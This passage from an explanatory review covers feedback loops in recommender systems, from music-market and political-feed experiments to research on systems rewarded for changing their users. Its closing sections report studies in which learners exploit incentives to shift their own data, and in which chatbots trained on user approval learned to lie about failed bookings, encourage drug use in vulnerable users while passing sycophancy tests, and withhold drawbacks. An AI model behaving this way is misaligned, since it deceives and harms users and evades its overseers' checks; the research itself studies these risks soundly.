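Salganik and Watts got similar results when they repeated the sorted version with 2,930 new participants. This group was older, with 63% aged at least 35, compared with 10% in the earlier sorted experiment.

In *Social influence leads to the formation of diverse local trends*, Epstein, Groh and colleagues (2021) replaced the songs with AI-generated pictures of hybrid animals, which nobody could have seen before. They divided visitors among 16 worlds, half of which displayed vote counts and made pictures with more votes larger. Social influence again produced an unpredictable market dominated by a few winners. It could also lead worlds to favour different kinds of animal, and these local trends were ultimately more diverse. Copying can therefore make people within a group more alike while increasing the differences between groups, so a platform that measures only one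 of these effects could draw the wrong conclusion.

Epstein and colleagues review other experiments that help explain this result. In the sorted music market, the most popular songs had both the highest counts and the best positions, so nobody could tell which mattered more. Hogg and Lerman later separated the two and found that position had twice the effect of social influence. Abeliuk and colleagues likewise found that ranking contributed more to unpredictability. If these results apply to the music market, much of what looks like imitation was people starting at the top of a list. Their choices still depended on one another, but only because someone had decided to sort the list by popularity.

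Krumme and colleagues found that the counts influenced which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song once they had heard it. This weakens Chavalarias's reading of the experiment as a sign that social influence shapes preferences themselves, since the participants seem to have kept their own taste and applied it to a different selection of songs. Antenore and colleagues found no social influence in a laboratory experiment with only ten songs. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to the small number, since people who can try everything have little need for other people's choices. Users of a platform with millions of videos can try only a tiny fraction of them.

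None of these experiments involved a system that learns about individuals. *Recommender systems, stigmergy, and the tyranny of popularity* (2025) describes the music market as a simplified recommender. The market did have a feedback loop, but its software only counted downloads, without fitting a model. Everyone who visited a sorted world at the same moment saw the songs in the same order. Participants could take part only once, so the experiment could not show how a person changes over months of being predicted.

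### Why the urn never finds the better option

Hardt's stable-signal result is much more hopeful than the urn. Under its conditions, retraining recovers the quality of videos even when the ranking accounts for most of each click, whereas in the urn the effect of an early accident is permanent. The results differ because Hardt assumes that part of every outcome does not depend on earlier predictions, and the urn has no such part.

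Suppose that in Chavalarias's example of two networks, one newcomer in ten ignores the invitation and compares the networks, and that 60% of these people prefer network A. The other nine in ten still copy a random user. If A's current share is *p*, the next newcomer joins A with probability 0.06 + 0.9*p*. This equals *p* only at 60%, so A's share tends to rise when it is below 60% and fall when it is above. Every run now ends at 60%, although 90% of newcomers still copy.

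A's share can take an extremely long time to approach 60%. Each new user is a smaller fraction of the total, so halving the distance to 60% takes about 1,000 times as many users. If A has 80% of the first 1,000 users, its share will on average still be about 70% when there are a million. With the same 90% feedback, retraining on only the latest data would halve the distance in seven rounds, because each new model replaces the last one, while the urn keeps every ball. A platform that always retrains on its entire log would be nearly as slow as the urn.

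A stable signal isn't enough if people respond to rank instead of share. Suppose half the newcomers compare the networks and 60% of that half prefer A, while the other half join whichever is larger. A's share then settles at 80% if it gets ahead and at 30% if it falls behind. A list sorted by popularity is probably closer to this case than to the urn, which may be why sorting made the music market less predictable from one world to the next.

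The music market was not a pure Pólya urn, since the best songs rarely did badly. In a follow-up with 12,207 participants, *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts showed some participants counts that inverted the songs' true popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs recovered in the long run, as one would expect from a stable signal. People also downloaded fewer songs overall. It is impossible to say whether the other songs would eventually have recovered, because in a short experiment a very slow recovery looks the same as a permanent accident.

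The video platform could run this kind of test on its own model by dividing comparable visitors into eight groups, giving each group a copy of the same model, and retraining each copy only on its group's data. If video A came out ahead of B in all eight groups, its lead would probably reflect something about the video or its audience, provided the starting model didn't already favour it. If A won in four groups and B in the other four, the lead would be an accident. To test the still untested half of the conjecture, which concerns the people inside the system, the platform could also vary how strongly the ranking follows popularity and ask visitors how much influence they think they have over what becomes popular.

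## What experiments on recommender systems have found

Unlike a platform, outside researchers can't give each group of visitors its own copy of a model and retrain the copies separately. Most of them have therefore measured one part of the feedback loop at a time, such as how a result's position affects clicks or how a feed affects its readers' opinions. Their findings can seem contradictory when they measured different parts of the loop.

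### Five loops in one platform

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 24 papers and sorted the feedback loops in them by where the feedback enters a system. They treat an automated decision as a chain that starts with a person who has some relevant characteristic nobody can observe directly, such as an interest in cooking. The system records features of that person, a model turns the features into a prediction, and the prediction leads to a decision, such as recommending a video. The system then records the outcome. The decision can feed back into this chain in five places.

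| Loop | What the decision changes | On the video platform |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | People who dislike their list leave, and the log no longer covers them |
| Individual | The person | Watching cooking videos makes a visitor like cooking more |
| Feature | The recorded description of the person | The list fills a visitor's profile with cooking, whatever they like |
| Outcome | The result that the system records | The top position adds five seconds to a video's watch time |
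| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | The log has no watch times for videos the platform never showed |

The individual loop produces preference shift, meaning that the system changes what a user wants. The other four loops can operate even if no one's tastes change. Performative prediction combines all five into a single distribution map, which makes it easier to prove that retraining converges but doesn't help in deciding what to fix. For example, showing some videos at random would fill gaps in the training data but wouldn't bring back people who have left.

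Pagan and colleagues simulated several of these loops on a platform with 1,000 users and one video. In the sampling example, one group had an average interest in the video of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the other 0.3. Anyone who did not get the recommendation left, and a newcomer took their place. The chance that the newcomer came from the first group equalled that group's current share of users. Over 10,000 steps, the second group shrank from 504 people to 89. Its remaining members were unusually interested in the video, so the group would have appeared to like it in the platform's records.

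In their feature example, the system began by underestimating the second group's interest by 0.2, but feedback had almost eliminated the error after 50,000 steps, because each recommendation produced new, accurate information about the user. The correction depended on that information being accurate. In the earlier cooking profile example, the list itself shaped the new information, so a misleading profile could last forever.

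### Similar behaviour with fixed tastes

An early simulation showed that recommender systems can affect what users choose even when their preferences stay the same. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) modeled communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items arrived in each round, and each user chose one item they had not chosen before. Users picked the item with the highest score, which was their expected enjoyment multiplied by n^(−0.8) for an item in place n on their list. To be chosen over the first item, the second therefore had to offer about 1.7 times as much expected enjoyment, and the tenth about 6.3 times as much.

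The researchers compared several common ranking methods against a random order and an ideal order based on users' true tastes. They trained each method either once, after 50 rounds, or in every round from the tenth onwards. To measure how alike people had become, they paired each user with the user the recommender treated as most similar, and divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one had chosen. Two users with 50 items each and 20 in common would score 20/80, or 0.25. The researchers compared each pair's score with the same pair's score under the ideal ranking.

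When the recommender was trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than they would have under the ideal ranking, but the difference soon faded. With constant retraining, every method except the random one made choices more alike than the ideal ranking did, and this gap kept growing without making users any better off. Users whose choices had come closest to their neighbour's tended to lose the most. Logs of people behaving more and more alike are therefore not evidence that their tastes are converging.

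Hardt's stable-signal result, which also assumes that quality doesn't change, is far more favorable to retraining. Missing data is one reason for the difference. Hardt requires every video to appear in the log sometimes, whereas Chaney and colleagues' users each chose one item per round while ten new ones arrived, so at least nine-tenths of the possible user-item pairs never produced a record. In a preliminary trial, weighting the records to correct for what the recommender had shown made users both better off and less alike.

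The users in this model never get bored, leave or change their minds. The formula for position is also an assumption, although the researchers got similar results with other formulas. *T-RECS* (2021), a tool for simulating recommenders, includes a version of the model with both training schedules, which makes it easier to test how much such assumptions matter.

### When interests run to extremes

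Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, studied the individual loop instead. They let a user's interest in an item change each time the system shows it, and asked when the interest would grow without limit in either direction. In their simplest version, the next interest is

(1 + k) × current interest + b

This is the rule behind Kauffman's series, with 1 + k in place of a. If k is between −2 and 0, the interest settles at −b/k however often the item appears. If k is positive, the interest grows without limit unless it starts at exactly −b/k. With k = 1 and b = 1, an interest that starts at 0 follows the same sequence as before, 1, 3, 7 and 15.

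Real reactions depend partly on chance, so Jiang and colleagues also proved a version with random steps. An interest runs to an extreme and stays there if each step has a limited size and, beyond some level, the average step moves the interest further from neutral by at least a fixed amount. The second condition means that strong likes tend to grow and strong dislikes tend to deepen.

In their simulation, a user with interest μ clicks with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). A click adds δ to the interest, and ignoring the item subtracts δ. If δ is 0.01 and the interest is 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so the average change is 0.01 × (0.73 − 0.27), or about +0.005. At an interest of −1, it is about −0.005. In both cases the average change is away from zero, and the interest eventually keeps moving farther from zero in one direction.

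Jiang and colleagues drew δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01 and concluded that the interest in every item would go to an extreme. This is true only when δ is positive. When δ is negative, each click makes the user slightly tired of the item, and on average the interest moves back towards zero. Only a weaker theorem then applies, which requires just some chance of a step away from zero at every level. It guarantees that the interest will eventually pass any limit, but with δ = −0.01 getting from 0 to 1 would take more than 10^20 showings on average.

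Whether interests move to extremes therefore depends mainly on whether consuming something makes people want more of it or less. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this empirical question is hard to answer because researchers can't observe interests directly and have to measure them through a proxy.

Where consuming items does increase users' interest in them, the recommender affects how quickly interests change. With 100 items and five on each list, interests moved most slowly when the lists were random. They moved faster under a system with perfect information about users' current interests, and fastest under one that also had information about which items were most habit-forming. Better predictions therefore sped up the drift. Steadily adding new items stopped it, but only in systems that kept trying unfamiliar items. The two perfectly informed systems kept recommending old favourites.

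If a platform removed its recommendations, the users in Chaney and colleagues' simulation would go back to choosing by their own tastes, because those never changed, while the users in Jiang and colleagues' simulation would keep the interests they had acquired.

### How much a platform can change what people do

Performative power measures how much a company could change people's behaviour by changing its algorithm. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

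P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

U is the set of people, z(u) is person u's current data, and z_f(u) is what that data would be if the company took action f. For each action, one computes how far each person's data would move and averages over everyone, then picks the action with the largest average. The main example is also a video platform that predicts watch time.

Suppose the platform has three visitors and two alternative rankings. The first would change their daily viewing of cooking videos by +6, −6 and 0 minutes, and the second by +3 minutes each. The changes under the first ranking average zero, but their average size is four minutes, compared with three for the second. If these are the only options, the platform's performative power is four minutes, the larger of these averages. Opposite changes don't cancel out, so the measure captures a platform's influence even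 when it increases some people's viewing and reduces others'.

Researchers can estimate this number without knowing why people respond, so von Foerster's doubts about identifying people's rules don't prevent this. A single experiment gives only a lower limit, because an untested action might have a larger effect. Hardt and colleagues also show in a theoretical model that competition between two firms can reduce the power to zero when their services are perfectly interchangeable.

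In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured a version of performative power for online search. Their example was an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. They wrote a browser extension that rearranged search results at random before the page appeared. Over five months, 85 volunteers recruited personally or by email produced 56,971 clicks. The researchers discarded each person's first four days and some unreliable records, which left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

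| Change on Google | Share of clicks for the affected result | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| First result moves to second place | From 43% to 24% | 44% |
| First result moves to third place | Down by 27 percentage points | 63% |
| Second result moves to third place | Down by 6 percentage points | 39% |

About 3% of the searches had shopping boxes. In these searches, moving the first result down one place and showing the boxes and advertisements above it reduced its clicks by 66%.

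In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings were close to performatively stable, like either order of the two videos in the opening example. But Google's usual first result got more clicks in first place than the other results did there. Position and relevance both mattered, which gives some support to Hardt's assumption that part of the outcome does not depend on the ranking.

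This experiment measures the effect of exposure on clicks well, although the volunteers were few and not a random sample. To mix the arrangements, the researchers also had to assume that a rearranged page did not affect how the same person behaved in later searches. They kept the changes small partly for this reason.

Interference between people is another limitation. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that the effect of position gives a lower limit on performative power only if one person's treatment does not affect another's behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for private searches, but it failed in the music market, where each download changed the list that later visitors saw.

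Companies and regulators can sometimes estimate how far a platform steers consumption without running a new experiment. *Causal Inference out of Control* (2023) gives conditions under which researchers can do this from records of the platform's repeated interactions with people. An algorithm usually treats similar people the same way, so the records contain few comparisons between similar people who were treated differently. Researchers using these records have to rely on assumptions about the interactions because they can't randomise the treatment, as they could in an experiment.

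### Three experiments on political feeds

Clicks are easy to record, but measuring effects on opinions requires surveys. Researchers have run several large experiments on political opinions, partly because many people suspect that feed algorithms make politics more hostile. *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports research done with Meta during the 2020 US election. Two later experiments on X did not need the platform's cooperation. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025), researchers moved hostile posts up or down in the feed. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), researchers paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one.

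| Experiment | People and length | Change to the feed | Effect on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Consenting Facebook and Instagram users, 2020 election | Chronological order in place of the algorithm | None detected |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 X users, ten days in 2024 | Fewer hostile posts | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | The same experiment | More hostile posts | 2.5 degrees colder |
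| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 X users, seven weeks in 2023 | Algorithm switched on | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | The same experiment | Algorithm switched off | None detected |

In Guess and colleagues' experiment, people with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, and those on Facebook also saw less uncivil content. The chronological feeds did not measurably change people's political attitudes or polarisation. According to *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, researchers in the same collaboration also tried showing fewer posts from like-minded sources and removing reshared posts, and neither changed attitudes.

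Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to check each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and a browser extension to move the posts that expressed at least four of them. According to the 2024 version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, the first three days served as a baseline, so the changed feed lasted only a week. One group saw 91% fewer such posts than its control group, and the other saw 23% more. Both results in the table are on a scale from 0 to 100 and only just reached statistical significance, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.15 to 4.06 and −4.79 to −0.17. But they point in opposite directions, as one would expect if the posts were the cause, and surveys inside the feed gave similar or larger effects. About three-quarters of the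 participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so few are likely to have answered to please the researchers.

Gauthier and colleagues asked about current issues as well as parties. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, seven weeks of using the algorithmic feed raised the share who found the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points. It lowered the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president by 7.4 points. A combined index of opinions on policy and current events moved by 0.12 standard deviations, enough to take someone from the middle of the sample to about the 55th percentile. Party identification and feelings towards the other party did not change. The effects were mostly among Republicans and independents.

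The researchers also recorded the first 100 posts that some participants saw in each type of feed, so they could compare the algorithm's selection with its effects. The algorithmic feed had 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed and 27% more from political activists. It also had about 20% more posts with conservative content and 3% more with liberal content.

Such an audit measures only exposure. YouTube is the closest real counterpart to the video platform, and Gauthier and colleagues report that studies of its algorithm have found little evidence of filter bubbles, feeds that narrow and polarise what people see. Even if that is right, a varied list can still favour whichever video is at the top, and someone can develop a stronger taste from a list that never narrows.

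### What happened when the algorithm was switched off

Among people who gave up the algorithmic feed, Gauthier and colleagues estimated that the index of opinions changed by +0.02, which was not statistically significant. If opinions depended only on the current feed, the index should have fallen by about 0.12, reversing the effect of switching the algorithm on. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference, because this part of the sample had 3,759 people, three times as many as the part that switched the algorithm on. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026), co-author Philine Widmer calls the asymmetry "the most striking finding for us".

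The researchers' explanation is that people follow accounts the algorithm shows them and keep following them. Among those who switched the algorithm on, the share following conservative accounts rose by 3.7 percentage points. After the seven weeks, posts by conservative accounts were 9 percentage points more common in these people's chronological feeds than in those of people who had never switched, a 60% increase. If they had then returned to the chronological feed, the algorithm would still have influenced what they saw.

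This is evidence of memory in the loop, but much of the memory may be on the platform rather than in people's heads. In Pagan and colleagues' terms, a list of followed accounts is a recorded feature, whereas an opinion belongs to the individual. If the list keeps the effect going, X could invite people to review the accounts they followed after a recommendation, but clearing the list would do little if their opinions have changed.

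The asymmetry could also reflect differences between the two groups of users. Three-quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, while the rest had chosen the chronological one, and people who make that choice may react differently. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other recorded characteristics, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out unrecorded ones, such as a desire for control. To help separate the explanations, the researchers could add a third phase in which they switch the algorithm on for some chronological users and later switch it off again, restoring the original list of accounts for half of them. If opinions returned to their old level only in that half, changes to the list would account for most of the lasting effect.

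The explanation also reconciles results that seem to conflict. Guess and colleagues removed an algorithm that people had already used, so their null result doesn't show that the algorithm had no effect when people first used it. Piccardi and colleagues used an extension to move hostile posts lower in the feeds of people who were used to seeing them, and feelings changed within a week. The extension moved down hostile posts from every account, including followed ones, whereas a chronological feed leaves those posts in place. Gauthier and colleagues make a similar point about experiments in which people leave a platform completely, such as one in 2018 in which deactivating Facebook reduced political polarisation.

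Von Foerster's non-trivial machine describes this situation better than the basic distribution map, which has no memory. Brown and colleagues' version of the map assumes that memory fades, but seven weeks is too short to tell slow fading from a permanent change. Von Foerster's idea is a good reason to check whether history matters, but researchers needed an experiment to find a likely place where it is stored.

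### The missing link through retraining

The effect of position on clicks is the best-measured link, because experimenters can change an item's position thousands of times and see the result immediately. The effect of feeds on opinions is less certain, because the measured effects are small, come from a few platforms, and depend on exactly what the researchers changed. How clicks become training data is mostly a matter of engineering, and companies could document it. Chaney and colleagues recommend that companies at least log what the recommender was doing alongside what people did.

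Hardly anyone outside a company can observe how changes in people's behaviour change the model, and how the changed model then affects people. A browser extension can alter what someone sees but not what the platform learns. The volunteers' clicks in the search experiment did reach Google, but clicks from 85 people could hardly have changed its next model. Platforms also change their algorithms for other reasons, sometimes during a study and without telling the researchers.

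Even a company with full access can miss the effect if it runs an ordinary test. Suppose each minute added to a video's predicted watch time makes people watch it for 30 seconds longer, and the company adds four minutes to the prediction for half of its visitors. Those visitors watch for two minutes longer than the rest. The company then trains one new model on everyone's records, and the prediction for both groups is now one minute higher than it was before the test. Comparing the groups no longer shows any effect because both get the same prediction. To see the whole effect, the company would have to keep a separate model for each group, and each group would need enough data to train one.

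Small effects on behaviour also matter more in a feedback loop than in a single comparison. In the 2024 version of their paper, Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect on engagement and suggested that any real effect would be small. People who saw more hostile posts reshared 1.07% of posts, compared with 0.52% in the control group. This difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, a platform that learns from reshares would receive about twice as strong a signal in favour of such feeds.

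Gauthier and colleagues came closest to observing a full feedback loop, in which the feed recommends accounts, people follow them, and those follows change what the feed shows. This loop depends on each person's record on the platform, so it can occur even if the model is never retrained. None of these experiments measured how the participants' new behaviour changed the model for other users.

### Whether short experiments miss slow change

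People use these platforms for years, so an experiment of a week or two could miss gradual change. If interests reinforce themselves, the gap between short-term and long-term effects can be far larger than it was for the audience that remembered its previous watch time. In the invented example below, two visitors start with an interest of 1. One visitor's interest grows by 1% a day. The other's grows just as fast at first but levels off at 2.

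| Time | Interest that keeps growing | Interest that levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 7 weeks | 1.63 | 1.39 |
| 1 year | 37.8 | 1.97 |

Nobody could tell these visitors apart after a week, but a large and precise experiment might detect a difference after seven. Researchers therefore need long observation to answer Jiang and colleagues' question of whether consumption builds an appetite or satisfies one, even if the first effects appear quickly.

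Party identification, which did not change during the seven weeks on X, may be another example. In the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift. That is plausible, but party identification would also have stayed the same if feeds never affected it.

One reply to the objection is that long-term effects can't be estimated by multiplying short-term effects by time. Piccardi and colleagues found that a week with fewer hostile posts warmed people's feelings toward the other party by 2.1 degrees, which they compare to about three years of change among Americans. If every further week added another 2.1 degrees, people would warm by about 110 degrees in a year, on a scale that ends at 100. The effect must level off or fade at some point. Some fading already appeared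 in the experiment, where changes in anger and sadness showed up in surveys inside the feed but were not significant in the survey after the experiment ended.

A second reply is that researchers can take the algorithm away from people who have already used it for years. But the asymmetry on X shows that removing the algorithm may show no effect even if its past effect was large. It is better to start with people who have not used the algorithm, though they are unusual on a platform where it is the default.

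Longer experiments would help, but participants drop out or stop following instructions, and the platform may replace the algorithm before the experiment ends. A more practical design would keep a small, randomly chosen group of new users on a simple feed for years and survey them regularly alongside everyone else. Only the platform could run this at scale, and it would have to decide in advance which changes in its users to measure.

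## Systems that are rewarded for changing their users

The experiments on X showed that a feed can shift its readers' opinions, but not whether X's training favoured a feed with that effect. A ranking model may change people as a side effect of predicting their next click, but if changing them raises the model's score, training may also select for that effect. These cases need different remedies, because better predictions can prevent an accidental change but make a rewarded change more effective.

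### A change that pays off in the second session

Suppose the video platform shows one video per session, and a visitor would watch a cooking video for 10 minutes or an episode of a drama for 6. After one episode, they would watch the next for 18 minutes, but they would still watch a cooking video for 10.

| First session | Second session | Total watch time |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | Cooking | 10 + 10 = 20 minutes |
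| Cooking | Drama | 10 + 6 = 16 minutes |
| Drama | Cooking | 6 + 10 = 16 minutes |
| Drama | Drama | 6 + 18 = 24 minutes |

A system that maximises watch time in the current session shows cooking both times. A system that maximises the total over both sessions shows drama both times, giving up four minutes in the first session to gain eight in the second. It reaches the highest total by changing the visitor's tastes, even though its objective doesn't include them.

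The one-session system could have the same effect by accident. If it wrongly predicted 12 minutes for the first episode, it would show the drama, and the visitor would get hooked. Correcting the prediction would prevent this, whereas the two-session system chooses the drama because its predictions are correct.

The table doesn't show whether the visitor is worse off. The numbers could be identical if the drama were replaced by a series of astronomy lectures that are dull at first and fascinating later, and many people would be glad that the platform had kept showing them.

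Performative prediction can also reward a model for changing its users. In the earlier example of finishing rates, the performatively optimal model lowered its loss by making visitors more predictable. Ordinary retraining settles at the stable model instead. But the platform would get closer to the optimal model if it ran several models on separate groups of visitors and kept the one with the lowest loss on its own group's data.

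### How the learning set-up exposes the incentive

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* that this kind of comparison can change what a system learns even if the performance measure stays the same. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. On the video platform, this would include people leaving as well as people acquiring new interests. A learner has an incentive to cause such a shift whenever the shift would improve its performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited capacity and training.

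In their simplest test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 in the next round. Predicting just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error. If the first number normally has a variance of 1, doing this also reduces the next round's expected error by 1, for an overall reduction of about 0.75 per round. The researchers count this as a failure because they want the learner to predict well, not to make the numbers easier to predict.

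Learners almost never used the trick under ordinary training, which adjusts their predictions to reduce the current error. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. In large populations, the learners often used the trick. A learner that happened to predict above 0.5 had smaller errors afterwards, so the procedure was more likely to copy it.

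Setting a learner to ignore future rewards does not reliably hide the incentive either. In another test, a learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting adds half a point to the current round's reward but takes one point from the next round's, so a learner that counts only the current round should defect. Yet in three of five runs, Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, cooperated 80% to 90% of the time, even with no population of learners. The learner usually repeated its previous move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where its earlier cooperation had already raised the reward.

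Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less likely to return depending on how much they liked the top article. In 20 trials, population-based training made the recommender's predictions accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further and the mix of users change faster. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained. The results show that the training method can strengthen a shift that would happen anyway, but not how strongly real readers react, because the researchers built users' reactions into the simulation.

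Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner changes its environment, another gets the benefit. This reduced the behaviour to nearly normal levels in the simple tests but did not work in the news simulation.

These results suggest that a company can create the incentive without knowing it. Suppose the video platform tests 20 ranking models for a month, each on its own group of visitors, and keeps the model with the longest watch time. Even if each model predicts only the next view, this selection rewards any change a model made in its visitors that increased their watch time over the month. The staff are then selecting models as population-based training does. They could imitate context swapping by moving visitors to a different model every day, but the news simulation gives little reason to rely on this.

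### Penalising preference shift

Another approach is to penalize a recommender for the changes it causes in its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this before deployment. The researchers train a model to estimate each user's next preferences from logs of the lists users saw and the items they chose. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices and train the model until its estimates predict the logged choices well. The model can then simulate how the same users' preferences would change under a recommender that has never been deployed.

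To decide which changes to penalise, the researchers compare a user's current preferences with their initial ones and with their "natural" ones, meaning those they would have developed if the lists were random. The researchers call changes under random lists natural preference shifts. The penalised recommender scores the items people choose by their current, initial and natural preferences, and maximises the sum of the three scores. Converting someone to content they would otherwise have disliked scores well by the current preferences and badly by the other two.

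The researchers tested this on simulated users who were more predictable when they had certain tastes. A recommender could get more engagement from predictable users, so it could increase engagement by shifting users towards those tastes.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
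| Long-term engagement, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but its choices had slightly negative value when judged by its users' original preferences. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

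In practice the company would have to rely on the learned model of its users. That model still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one, but it overestimated the total for the unpenalised one, which changed people most, giving 8.91 when the true total was 6.33.

The random list is a questionable reference point. Even in the simulation, it moved users' tastes, in roughly the opposite direction to the recommenders. On a platform with millions of videos, a random list would consist mostly of videos that hardly anyone wants to see, and the tastes someone would develop from it would not be natural.

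### Which version of a person to serve

Even a perfect forecast of how people will change would not settle whose judgement should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which uses a single reward function to score every action, to cover this problem. In the extended model, the reward function depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

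In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would score the first exposure at −100. Exposure turns him into an enthusiast, who scores each further exposure at +100. After three exposures, the running total is +100, so a system that adds up his reactions as they occur will convert him. The paper compares eight objectives. Five of them differ mainly in which version of Bob does the judging:

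| Who judges | What happens to Bob | General weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at each moment | The system converts him if it plans at least three steps ahead | Later approval can outweigh earlier objections |
| Bob at the end | The system converts him even if it plans only one step ahead | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob at the start | The system leaves him alone | If he starts as an enthusiast, it keeps him one |
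| Bob as he would be without the system | The system leaves him alone | It won't help people to develop beyond where they would have got anyway |
| Every version of Bob that could arise | The system leaves him alone | Doing nothing is often the only permitted action |

The other three objectives limit the system to planning one step ahead, have it serve preferences that the designer considers correct, or forbid any departure from how people would have changed without the system. Each has its own problems. For example, planning one step ahead favours clickbait because users lose trust only later. YouTube explored longer planning partly for this reason.

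A system that serves a person's initial wishes can also change that person. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves this ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though his new self would rate each further day as a poet at −10.

Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome, as the astronomy lectures did in the two-session example. We therefore can't tell from the mathematics which influence is legitimate. Many teachers would fail the safest of the objectives, which requires every possible version of the person to be at least as well off as without the system.

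Later papers address parts of this problem. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which an AI system should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it might ignore. It concludes that telling them apart requires knowing why the person changed. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) moves from one user to a population and warns that systems strongly aligned with people's past preferences will fit a changing society less and less well. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that systems will change people. It compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline system, then caps both the total difference and the change in any single step.

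A cap is easier to enforce than a theory of legitimate influence, but it depends just as heavily on the baseline. Suppose a visitor's share of cooking videos falls from 60% to 40% in a year, and the cap lets the platform cause a shift of up to 10 points. If the baseline is random lists, and the share would have fallen to 45% with them, the platform caused 5 points of the shift and is within the cap. If the baseline is a list of the channels the visitor follows, and the share would have stayed at 60% with it, the platform caused all 20 points and is over the cap. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right baseline depends on culture and on a person's stage of development. A company that chooses its own baseline can therefore largely determine whether it complies.

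### Training on users' approval

A video platform has to infer approval from watch time, but chatbot users can show approval or disapproval directly by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when language models are trained on this kind of feedback, using simulated users and fairly small models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each round of training made the model more likely to give responses like those that got a thumbs-up and less likely to give responses like those that got a thumbs-down.

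Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, users could not see the error and tended to give the model lower ratings if it reported the failure, so the model learned to claim that it had made the booking. A therapy chatbot learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement. When only 2% of the therapy users would reward such responses, the chatbot learned to recognise those users from hints about their character and gave everyone else appropriate advice. In that case, its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxicity were the same as before training.

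The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the therapy chatbot from behaving harmfully. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the booking assistant from lying, but the assistant then learned to talk people out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

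The experiment shows that a small amount of feedback rewarding bad behaviour is enough to train a model to behave badly. It can't show how many real people would give such feedback, because the researchers designed the simulated users to give it. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the models did not have to plan far ahead.

Most of this training rewarded the model for pleasing users rather than changing them, since the therapy users already wanted encouragement. In the clearest exception, simulated users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. This set-up is the chatbot equivalent of the drama series, though Williams and colleagues call it unrealistic.

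### The GPT-4o update

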